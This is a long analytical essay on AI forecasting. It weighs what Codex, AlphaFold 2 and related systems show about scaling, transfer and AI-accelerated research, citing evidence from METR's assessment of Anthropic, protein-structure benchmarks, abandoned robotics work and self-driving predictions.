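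At Codex's scale, pretraining on English would have helped about as much as training on 8 percent more code. If code follows the January 2020 scaling laws for text, that would lower the loss by less than 1 percent, too little to notice in a pass rate. The last rows of the table are well outside the range in which the formula fits, and Codex was larger than the models Hernandez and colleagues trained. But their experiments with plentiful data also suggest that pretraining helps little at this scale. In those experiments, pretraining made small models worse, as if their weights had become hard to change. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and did not know whether it would also happen to large models.

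The two papers therefore agree that a language model's knowledge of English helps it greatly in learning Python when there is little Python to learn from, but hardly at all when there is as much as Codex had. In the formula from *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), the benefit of pretraining also shrinks as the amount of data for the new task grows. That study notes that Hernandez and colleagues tested only the step from English to Python and did not vary the amount of pretraining data.

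Text from the web contains some Python, so the models may have learned it directly rather than by transfer from text. Without any deliberate training on Python, the larger models did about as well as if they had seen an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of their text. Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, this would have doubled the effective amount of Python. It increased 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from text.

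They also estimated that training a model of GPT-3's size on text alone teaches it about as much Python as training it on 370 million characters of Python would. That is about 0.2 percent of Codex's dataset, which fits with GPT models writing a few simple functions but failing HumanEval.

Codex is good evidence that methods are general in the sense that the same recipe works in a new domain if someone collects enough data there and trains again. It is almost no evidence that a model can use what it learned in one domain to do well in another where data are scarce, since Codex had plenty of data and did not benefit from the earlier training. Someone who thinks AGI will need skills for which there is little data, such as running a company or a long research project, had more to learn about timelines from the transfer paper than from Codex.

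Codex was also the least surprising of the four results as a test of the scaling claim. It was a smaller GPT model with extra training on code, and in July 2020 people had already seen GPT-3 write working code for web pages. In the worked example on repeated successes, Codex would be another likely success that depends on the same claim about data-rich domains.

### Using AI to speed up AI research

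Codex could also shorten timelines by speeding up AI research, as Irpan had expected models that write code to do. In her 2022 update, Cotra gave the automation of AI research as her first reason for a shorter timeline.

She had lowered her bar for TAI from automating science in general to automating most AI research, because she thought that automating AI research would speed up AI progress and soon produce AI that could automate the rest of science. If people were ten years of work away from building an AI scientist, AI developers that made progress ten times faster would cut that to one year.

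Cotra thought AI research would be easier to automate than most sciences. There is a huge amount of code to train on, including companies' private code and perhaps recordings of what engineers type. Code also contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind the result. Machine learning also has a clear set of things to try, such as small changes to a network's design or training algorithm. A model might therefore speed up research a great deal by doing short tasks similar to those it had trained on.

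Codex is close to an early version of the system Cotra describes. If she is right, its need for enormous amounts of code is not a serious obstacle, because the code exists. Its trouble with chains of instructions is a bigger problem, since a research project consists of many steps that depend on one another. Cotra thought the models of 2022 could automate small parts of a researcher's work, though she did not claim they could do whole projects. She thought later models would take over larger and more complex parts.

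The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's argument assumes human labour is the main limit on AI research. He thought computation was often the limit, even in small experiments, and especially in work on the largest models. His examples were two systems behind the fast benchmark progress she had cited. Minerva, which did well at mathematics, combined a very large existing model with known techniques. Chinchilla used the same design and amount of training computation as an earlier model, Gopher, and its developers improved on Gopher by choosing the model's size and amount of data more carefully. Both systems needed massive computation, so faster researchers would still have had to wait for the computers. He accepted that labour limits work on better hardware and on software for very large training runs, but he thought this specialised work would be harder for AI to learn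 because much of it is secret.

A simple model shows how much the objection matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computation for research)^0.45

Ten times as much labour with the same computation then makes progress only 3.5 times faster. Cotra's ten years would shrink to 2.8, and reaching one would take 66 times as much labour. In this model, extra labour always helps, but less and less, and the limit could be stricter. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a 900-fold increase in research labour. One of the main conclusions was that computation for experiments would probably hold progress back.

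One historical reply to the stricter version is that the computation available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, while the number of people doing frontier research has grown by only three or four. If research needed the two in nearly fixed proportions, it is hard to see how it could have progressed steadily while their ratio changed so much. This makes a hard ceiling less plausible, but it does not show how much a large increase in labour alone would achieve.

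### AI-written code and AI research in 2026

Codex's successors now do much more programming work, but many of the figures come from the companies that sell them. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Even if all the extra code were useful, research would speed up by less than that. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, the engineer would finish the whole job only 1.8 times faster. Chen and colleagues made a similar point about Codex in 2021, noting that engineers also spend time conferring with coworkers, writing specifications and upgrading old systems.

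Anthropic also says that its Claude models led 26 percent of its research and development activities in August 2026, up from about 1 percent in March. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) explains that leading an activity means doing most of the work while a person supervises. None of the activities was fully autonomous. Claude agents picked out about 15,000 activities from internal messages and documents and rated the AI's share of the work, so Anthropic's models were rating their own contribution.

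The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but did not rule out 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty.

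This was more than some well-informed people had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Still, a factor of two is far below the factor of ten in her 2022 illustration, and people did most of the research, with AI as an assistant.

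The true effect may be smaller, because the estimate relies on an index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked on the transfer paper and on Codex, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping competitors go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard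 to know by how much.

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are inconclusive. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In a broader survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people's impressions of how much AI helped them had differed from the measured effect.

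Nostalgebraist's objection has come up again in this debate. METR was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli points out that a company also uses computation to test ideas, and that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more of it as AI made its researchers more productive. In the formula he uses, doubling labour alone makes progress 46 percent faster, while doubling both labour and computation makes it twice as fast. On that basis, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, a forecaster who expects AI research to keep speeding up also has to consider how long companies can keep buying more computers for experiments.

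## AlphaFold 2: a specialised system for protein structure

GPT-3, DALL-E and Codex all work by predicting the next token, and CLIP learned from the same sort of web data. AlphaFold 2 only predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind designed the network for that task, and its training depended on measurements that laboratories had gathered over decades.

### The prediction problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence, is easy to find because it follows from the DNA, but measuring the shape can take years of laboratory work. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, public databases held about 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 structures.

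In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein's sequence determines its shape, with some exceptions, so a computer should in principle be able to predict the shape from the sequence. Trying every shape is not feasible, since a typical protein could take up something like 10^300 of them. Simulating the forces between the atoms is also very slow. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) puts the limit of simulation at proteins of about 80 residues.

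The methods that finally made progress in the 2010s used evidence from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes even where their residues differ. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one, and the attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may fold properly again only if the other charge reverses too. Over many generations the two positions tend to change together, even if far apart along the chain. *CASP14*, an Oxford doctoral student's account of the 2020 contest, uses this example to explain how a program can compare related sequences, find positions that change together, and infer that they touch.

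### CASP and the GDT score

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but some may already have known the answers, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). In 1994 a group led by John Moult therefore started the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a blind test held every two years. Laboratories provide the sequences of about 100 proteins whose structures they have just measured but not published, or are about to measure. Teams submit their predictions within a few weeks. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

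The main score is the global distance test, GDT_TS or GDT for short. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many residues are close to their correct positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their correct positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 60 percent of the residues are within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2 Å, 92 percent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 83. A prediction that gets most of a protein right but puts one loose end in the wrong place still scores well, even though that mistake would greatly increase the average error.

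Random predictions score about 20. A score of 50 means the overall shape is roughly right, and Moult informally treats about 90 as competitive with laboratory methods.

| Contest | System | Median GDT, all targets | Median GDT, hardest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | Best team | – | about 40 |
| CASP13, 2018 | First AlphaFold | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| CASP14, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87.0 |

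The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. Scores on these had hardly improved for about ten years before the evolutionary methods began to work. The first AlphaFold combined those methods with a deep network and produced the best model for about a third of the targets. AlphaFold 2 produced the best model for 88 of 97. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median backbone error of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best system. These figures leave out the worst-predicted 5 percent of residues in each protein. With all residues included, AlphaFold 2's median error was about 1.6 Å.

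CASP also ranks teams by adding up how many standard deviations above the average their models score on each target. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a later review, gives totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for David Baker's group, which came second. In 2018 the first AlphaFold had won by 52.8 to 36.6, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. The two contests used different targets, but the lead had clearly grown.

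The result was so far ahead of the field that some people were suspicious. The assessors measured how closely the 2020 targets resembled known structures and found them the hardest yet, so an easy year could not explain the result. Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors, recall that in August 2020, before they knew who had made the predictions, Nick Grishin said that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow".

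For almost ten years, their own laboratory had been unable to interpret its X-ray data for one protein. The protein's structure was unknown, so it could not have been leaked. They solved it readily using AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point, while the other teams' models were too inaccurate to be much help. Jumper and colleagues later tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close relative in it. The median error was 1.46 Å, so the system's accuracy did not depend on CASP's choice of proteins.

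### An expert who had expected it later

After the 2018 contest, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had built one of the first networks to predict structure directly from sequence, published a forecast in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. He estimated that the first AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. If that pace continued, he thought, systems would get the overall shape of most proteins right in another four years. He saw no particular reason to expect it to continue without new ideas, since laboratories were not measuring new structures at an increasing rate. He expected scores above 90 only in the late 2020s.

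In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) recalls that when he heard DeepMind would declare the protein structure problem solved, he guessed that its median score was about 80. A few days later he learned that the score was higher. "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid", he wrote. He had thought that such accuracy might not be possible without simulating the physics.

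AlQuraishi's forecast is some of the best evidence in the debate about the four results that AI was progressing faster than experts expected. He knew the field, had a numerical score to forecast, and had already seen DeepMind beat expectations once, but he still expected the advance to come most of a decade later than it did.

But he also noted that the second-best team in 2020 had reached about the accuracy he had expected from the whole field by 2022. Without DeepMind, his forecast would have been only slightly too slow, so most of the surprise came from one team's performance. Some of the other teams' progress also came from DeepMind, because many of them had adopted ideas from the first AlphaFold.

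AlQuraishi credited the people on that team first, and then DeepMind's organisation, because its researchers were experienced professionals with little administrative work and a common goal, whereas university laboratories train students who soon leave and who each need their own results. He gave money and computation a smaller role. If he is right, someone forecasting progress on another scientific problem should ask whether a similar team is about to work on it, which general trends in algorithms or computer chips will not show.

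### The dispute over "solved"

In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), one of the organisers called the problem "largely solved for single proteins". The press often left out the last three words. Two days later, the blog post *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (2020) raised several objections:

- Only two thirds of the predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements, and DeepMind did not know in advance exactly which ones.
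- Designing drugs requires positions accurate to about 0.3 Å, and even AlphaFold 2's best prediction had an error of 0.9 Å over all atoms.
- A system that learns from known structures may do worse on unusual shapes.
- Many of the most interesting proteins work as parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold 2 could not yet predict reliably.

Ten days later the post's author withdrew a joke about a satnav that is right 67 percent of the time, and added that the GDT score broadly reflects how closely a prediction matches the measured structure. Jumper and colleagues later addressed the first objection by reporting that AlphaFold 2 estimates how accurate its prediction is for each residue. On 10,795 proteins, these estimates matched the real accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.76), so a biologist can usually tell which parts of a prediction to trust.

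AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" but defined it narrowly. He meant that, given related sequences, the system could predict the structure of an ordinary single protein to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90 percent of the time. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether this would take a year or a century. He thought most of what remained, including complexes and unusual amino acids, was engineering, which might take more work than the original problem but no longer required an unknown discovery. He made an exception for the folding process itself, which AlphaFold 2 does not predict. Lupas and colleagues made a similar distinction and added that a protein's sequence also determines how it moves and what it binds to.

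AI forecasters did not need to settle this argument, because even the narrow version of the achievement had surprised the experts. But the argument does affect what kind of success AlphaFold 2 was. Bouatta and colleagues compared the system to a powerful new experimental technique, which gives biologists structures without explaining why proteins fold as they do.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

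DeepMind said little about its methods at the contest, and AlQuraishi complained that its talk "barely resembled a methods talk". The full description came in July 2021, in the paper by Jumper and colleagues:

1. **Alignment.** Standard search programs look through databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein. They line up the relatives so that each row is one protein and each column is one position in the chain. If a relative has a known structure, AlphaFold 2 can use that too.
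2. **Two tables.** The network turns the alignment into a table with a list of numbers for each residue in each sequence. It also keeps a second table, the pair representation, with a list of numbers for every pair of residues in the target protein. These lists encode how the two residues relate to each other, including how far apart they are likely to be.
3. **The Evoformer.** The tables pass through 48 blocks of a new design called the Evoformer. Each block uses attention to revise the alignment table, and the pair representation influences where that attention goes. The block also passes evidence about positions that change together from the alignment to the pair representation.
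4. **The structure module.** Up to this point the network has only tables. The structure module treats each residue as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start in the same place, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It can temporarily break the chain, which lets it correct all parts of the protein at once. Its form of attention works on positions in space, and turning the whole protein around does not affect the result.
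5. **Recycling.** The network takes its own output as an additional input and repeats the process, for four passes in total.

The main new idea in the Evoformer concerns triangles. If residue 10 is 5 Å from residue 50, and residue 50 is 6 Å from residue 90, then residues 10 and 90 cannot be more than 11 Å apart. A network that predicts each distance separately can break this rule and describe a shape that cannot exist. Earlier systems needed another program to sort out such contradictions. In the Evoformer, the entry for each pair takes account of the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair. One of the updates has roughly this form:

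z_ij ← z_ij + f( Σₖ a_ik × b_jk )

Here z_ij is the list of numbers for residues i and j. The network computes a_ik from its entry for i and k, and b_jk from its entry for j and k. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products over all residues k, and applies a learned function f. The formula gives the network the information it needs to learn consistent distances, but does not force them to be consistent.

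Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to read a structure from each of the 48 blocks, so that they could see how a prediction develops. Four passes gave 192 intermediate structures. For one two-part protein, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the structure several times and needed almost all of its depth.

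### Training on its own predictions

During training, a program lines up the predicted and measured structures on each residue in turn and measures how far every atom is from its correct place. It then adjusts every part of the network, from the layers that read the alignment table to those that produce the final positions, to reduce this error. In the first AlphaFold, the network was trained to predict distances, and a separate procedure then built the structure.

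AlphaFold 2 is also trained to fill in hidden residues in the alignment, a task borrowed from language models like BERT, which learn to fill in missing words. This helps the network learn how positions change together without anyone specifying which statistics to calculate.

Measured structures were scarce, so DeepMind used the system itself to make more training data. A first version of AlphaFold 2 predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences with no measured structure. Jumper and colleagues kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from the predictions and one quarter from measurements. They gave the new network fewer related sequences and only part of each protein, so it had to reach the same answers from less information. This improved accuracy considerably, although the system was already very accurate when trained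 only on measured structures.

### Size and computation compared with GPT-3

AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, and GPT-3 is nearly 1,900 times as large. DeepMind trained each model on 128 TPU v3 cores for about eleven days. At full speed, those cores do about 8 petaflop/s, so each training run used at most about 88 petaflop/s-days. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than 40 times as much, and the true ratio is probably larger because chips rarely run at full speed. The finished system combined five models, and DeepMind trained another to make the extra training data. Even six runs would have used about a seventh of GPT-3's computation.

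The number of parameters exaggerates the difference between AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3. In the main stage of training, AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 10 million protein segments of up to 256 residues, or roughly 2.6 billion residues. If the hardware ran at full speed, training used about 2 trillion operations per residue. If it ran at half speed, training used about 1 trillion, which is what GPT-3 used per token. A small network can use this much computation because it applies the same parameters repeatedly. A segment of 256 residues has 65,536 ordered pairs, and the triangle updates for each pair use up to 256 other residues. AlphaFold 2 took less computation to train than GPT-3 mostly because it was trained on about a hundredth as much data.

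Predictions needed a lot of computation at first. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that each protein took hours or days on 5 to 40 graphics processors, and AlQuraishi could not see why the design would need so much. The contest version did partly because it ran the network many times with different selections from the alignment. Jumper and colleagues later found that these repeated runs made almost no difference to accuracy. Without them, one processor could run one model on a protein of 384 residues in about a minute. By July 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for nearly every catalogued protein.

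### Whether it supports the generality claim

AlphaFold 2 came from a different laboratory than GPT-3, learned from different data and used much less computation. Its success therefore provides more independent evidence than DALL-E's or Codex's, but less evidence about GPT-3's approach.

Two ideas from language processing helped AlphaFold 2 predict protein structure: attention, which came from machine translation, and the fill-in task from BERT. Most earlier protein systems, including the first AlphaFold, used convolutional networks, which were developed for images and combine neighbouring points first. Bouatta and colleagues argue that this suits proteins badly, because residues far apart in the chain often touch in the folded protein. Attention can connect any two positions from the start.

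Still, AlphaFold 2 needed a great deal of redesign, whereas the generality claim is that methods carry over with little. DeepMind spent about four years on the two AlphaFold systems and threw out most of the first one. When Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time, they found that many mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. Attention was an important part of the system, but most of the rest was newly invented.

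Lupas and colleagues seem to disagree with AlphaFold 2's designers, Jumper and colleagues, about why it worked. Lupas's group suspects that removing human bias helped, and wonders whether the problem was simply too hard for people. Jumper's group credits the physical and geometric knowledge in the design with letting the network learn efficiently from limited data. Both explanations are partly right. DeepMind removed many hand-written rules about proteins, and the network learned to place hydrogen bonds, for instance, without a formula that rewards them. But DeepMind also built facts about three-dimensional space into the network.

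### Why it says little about scaling

The GPT-3 paper compared models of eight sizes. Jumper and colleagues did not report a similar comparison for AlphaFold 2, so nobody could derive a scaling law for it from their paper.

The reported effects of data look different from a power law, because more related sequences made little difference once the system had enough. Accuracy fell a lot when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than 100 brought only small gains. The databases of sequences from soil, seawater and other environments showed a similar pattern. Removing one of the two main databases lowered the average score by 0.4 or 0.7 points, depending on which was removed, while removing both lowered it by 6.1.

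DeepMind also could not simply have collected more structures, as OpenAI collected more web pages. Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go*, an article about a medical prize for AlphaFold, that the system rested on decades of experimental work. Bouatta and colleagues call it fortunate that the roughly 175,000 structures in the archive covered the range of protein shapes well enough. They doubt that the same approach would work as well for RNA.

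In December 2020, Clark wrote that scientists would explore nature by putting computation into systems like AlphaFold 2. The detailed paper, published seven months later, showed that computation had been one of the smaller obstacles. The paper fits better with Yudkowsky's view that the achievement lay in combining many ideas.

### AI for science or AGI

Protein structure suited DeepMind unusually well. Bouatta and colleagues compare it with Go, because both have a huge number of possibilities, a clear measure of success and a lot of data. AlQuraishi considered which problems DeepMind might attack next and found that they soon stopped meeting these conditions. Protein complexes were the obvious next step, but there was perhaps a tenth as much data on them. Data on how drug molecules bind to proteins were worse and often belonged to companies. For protein function, scientists would first have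 to decide what they were trying to predict. He thought that DeepMind's approach was very good at answering questions, but that the interesting part of most biology is finding the right question.

AlphaFold 2 therefore supports the claim that specialised AI can solve long-standing scientific problems. In the earlier calculation, this was the separate cause and was only weakly connected to TAI. An AGI would have to work out for itself what to measure and which data to gather, but people did all of this for AlphaFold 2, much of it before DeepMind existed.

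The result matters more to someone who expects narrow systems to transform the economy together, without any of them being general. That person needs to know how many valuable problems have both good data and a clear way to score solutions. AlQuraishi's list suggests that biology had only a few such problems in 2020. Other fields may have more, and scientists can create them by gathering data and organising a contest like CASP, though CASP had been running for 26 years when AlphaFold 2 won it.

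### Later systems with less expert design

If general methods would soon have matched AlphaFold 2 without the triangle updates and its other specialised components, then the expert design only brought the result forward a little. Later protein systems offer a test of this, because their developers removed parts of that design.

Meta's ESMFold, from 2022, replaced the alignment with ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in hidden residues in tens of millions of protein sequences. This is much closer to how GPT-3 learned. Larger versions of ESM-2, up to 15 billion parameters, captured more information about structure, which is consistent with the scaling claim. ESMFold is much faster than AlphaFold 2, and *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* recommends such models for large-scale work.

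But it was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins. It also kept AlphaFold 2's structure module and learned partly from AlphaFold 2's predicted structures. The leading automated systems at CASP15, in 2022, kept AlphaFold 2's design too. Those listed in *Petascale Homology Search for Structure Prediction* used AlphaFold 2 itself, a copy of it or its Evoformer. In 2024, *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* still advised biologists who wanted a single structure to use AlphaFold 2 and work on improving the alignment.

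Larger protein language models are sometimes worse at predicting the effects of mutations. On ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of these effects, the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 did better than the 3-billion and 15-billion versions. A model can get better at predicting which residues occur in nature without getting better at predicting whether a mutated protein will still work. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that a protein model's useful abilities will improve as its loss falls.

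DeepMind simplified the system in AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. It replaced the Evoformer with a simpler block, the Pairformer, and cut the processing of the alignment to four small blocks, according to *Analysing protein complexes in plant science*. It also replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, a type of network that had become popular for images, which works directly on the positions of atoms. AlphaFold 3 handles DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. This supports the generality claim better than AlphaFold 2 did, because the system does more with fewer specialised parts, although it kept the triangle updates.

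Apple's SimpleFold, released in 2025, has no triangle updates, pair representation or sequence alignment. It consists mostly of ordinary transformer blocks, and its largest version has 3 billion parameters. In Apple's tests it came close to AlphaFold 2 on some measures. At first sight, this suggests that AlphaFold 2's expert design was unnecessary.

SimpleFold's training data make that conclusion doubtful. Besides measured structures, it was trained on about 9 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, more than 50 times the number that laboratories had measured by 2020. It also took its input from ESM-2. SimpleFold shows that a general-purpose network can represent what AlphaFold 2 had learned, but not that such a network could have learned it from 170,000 structures.

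The expert design seems to have made up for a shortage of data. Once AlphaFold 2 existed, it could supply millions of examples for simpler networks to learn from. The same may happen in other sciences, but somebody would first have to build the specialised system. A forecaster who relies only on scaling would therefore expect results in those fields too early.

AlphaFold's design was still influential in 2026. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, from June of that year, calls AlphaFold 3 the de facto standard and notes that leading tools for designing new proteins rely on principles that AlphaFold introduced. In 2020, AlQuraishi had wondered whether a system that learns from families of related proteins would detect when a small change to one sequence alters its shape. The 2026 study examined this problem by deliberately changing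 sequences, and found that both AlphaFold and ESMFold could still predict the old structure where physics gives no reason to expect it. ESMFold uses a large language model instead of an alignment, so that substitution did not solve the problem.

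## What a less selective sample of results shows

DeepMind and OpenAI announced AlphaFold 2, DALL-E, CLIP and Codex because they worked. If many other attempts failed and went unreported, an impressive list may show little more than that some attempts succeed. The importance of this selection effect depends on the number of attempts.

### Four successes out of how many?

Suppose laboratories try AI in 20 domains, and each attempt has a 20 percent chance of a striking success. On average four will succeed, and the chance of at least four successes is 59 percent. If they had tried only four domains, the chance of four successes would be 0.2⁴, or about one in 600, but the announcements would look the same.

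The worked example on repeated successes assumed that the forecaster knew about every attempt. Suppose instead that she knows how many there were, but learns only that at least four succeeded. With the same probabilities as before, and C again the claim that large networks master most data-rich domains, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least four successes if C is false | Her probability of TAI by 2036 |
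|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 26% |
| 10 | 12% | 24% |
| 20 | 59% | 18% |
| 40 | 97% | 15% |

With 40 attempts, she can learn almost nothing from the list. She could learn far more from a full count, because if C were true, about 18 of 20 attempts should succeed, and 16 failures would nearly rule it out.

Nobody has a full count of AI successes and failures for 2020 and 2021, since developers rarely publicize failed projects. Searching for disappointments would bias the sample in the other direction. Tests chosen before the results were known are better evidence, though there are fewer of them.

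### OpenAI's robotics team

In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand manipulating a Rubik's Cube. In October 2020 it gave up robotics research and moved the team to other projects. The public learned of this only in July 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. AlphaFold 2, DALL-E, CLIP and the first version of Codex all came out during those nine months. A forecaster counting successes and failures in January 2021 would therefore have included AlphaFold 2, DALL-E and CLIP without any way of knowing that OpenAI had abandoned robotics.

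In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba says that OpenAI could make "gigantic progress whenever we have access to data", and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. The company's statement, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021) gives more fully, says that progress had been faster with other approaches, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its output. Money may also have been a factor, as *Bye Bye Bots* groups the closure with several retreats by well-known robotics companies that struggled with research costs, including Honda's closure of its Asimo subsidiary.

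Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, reports that Zaremba still believed "quite strongly" in the team's approach but judged that it was not the best route to AGI for the company. The closure is therefore only modest evidence against the generality claim. It matters most to someone whose definition of AGI or TAI includes physical work, and need not much change the timeline of someone who expects AI to do only intellectual work.

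### Self-driving cars and Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached about AI, self-driving cars and space travel. He scores them every New Year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he reported that 2020 had brought no surprises in AI.

He had a good case about cars, at least. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Chandler, Arizona, but remote staff still oversaw the cars. Cruise had announced driverless tests in San Francisco with an employee in the passenger seat and another watching remotely. In December 2020, Uber paid a new owner 400 million dollars to take its self-driving division. Tesla had no robotaxis on the road in 2020, though Elon Musk had said in 2019 that it would have a million.

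In March 2017, Brooks saved a website's list of 21 predictions about driverless cars. By January 2021, the dates of 12 had passed, and none of those 12 had come true. The list is better evidence than his examples because someone else compiled it before the outcomes were known, so he could not have picked it for its failures. It is good evidence that people who forecast AI in public can be much too optimistic, even about a well-funded field with plenty of talent.

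His own scorecard is weaker evidence. He mostly predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year, and such a prediction stays correct as long as the event hasn't happened. The AI predictions that had come due by 2021 were about what academics, journalists and investors thought of deep learning, not what any system could do. He predicted generally available dexterous robot hands no earlier than 2030 and a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048, so those predictions could not yet count for or against him.

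Brooks was also too dismissive of the successes. He compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its rambling would keep it out of any serious product. Within months, Codex was running inside Copilot. He thought AlphaFold 2 was a real advance on proteins but did not advance AI at all. He also shared the early complaint that nobody could tell its good predictions from its bad ones, a problem its confidence estimates later largely solved.

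Brooks may have been too cautious even about cars. He did not expect a driverless taxi service in a major US city with free choice of pickup points before 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. The service might still not meet Brooks's strict standard, because remote staff help in situations the cars can't handle alone, but it was much closer to what he had in mind than anything on the road in 2021.

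### Data, reliability and excuses

Zaremba's explanation suggests a defence of the scaling claim. If progress in robotics was slow because robots produce little data, it is not evidence about domains where data are plentiful. The delays to self-driving cars need a different explanation, because the cars record data all day. Brooks blames unusual situations and some fairly common parts of city driving.

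Self-driving cars also have to be more reliable than the systems of 2021 did. OpenAI could show the best of 512 pictures from DALL-E, and a programmer can discard a bad suggestion from Codex, but a car gets only one attempt at each junction. If a car has a 99.9 percent chance of handling each awkward situation correctly, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a mistake. Dramatic progress in demonstrations can therefore still leave a car years from being useful.

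A lack of data and the need for safety are both plausible explanations for failure, but people can use them to excuse any failure if they decide afterwards which domains had enough data or faced practical barriers. To test the data explanation, someone would have to state in advance how much data each domain has, how much is enough, and what would count as success by what date. If the explanation is right, domains above the threshold should succeed much more often than those below it, and a domain that crosses the threshold should start to improve.

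AlphaFold 2 makes the data threshold hard to set. CLIP learned from more than a thousand times as many images as AlphaFold 2 had measured protein structures. A threshold low enough to include protein structure would also include many domains where AI's results were unremarkable. A higher one would exclude AlphaFold 2, so its success could not count as evidence for the claim.

If practical barriers such as law or public caution were what held self-driving cars back, the cars should already have been driving as safely as people without any help. In early 2021 the companies still had people supervising their cars, which suggests that the technology was not ready.

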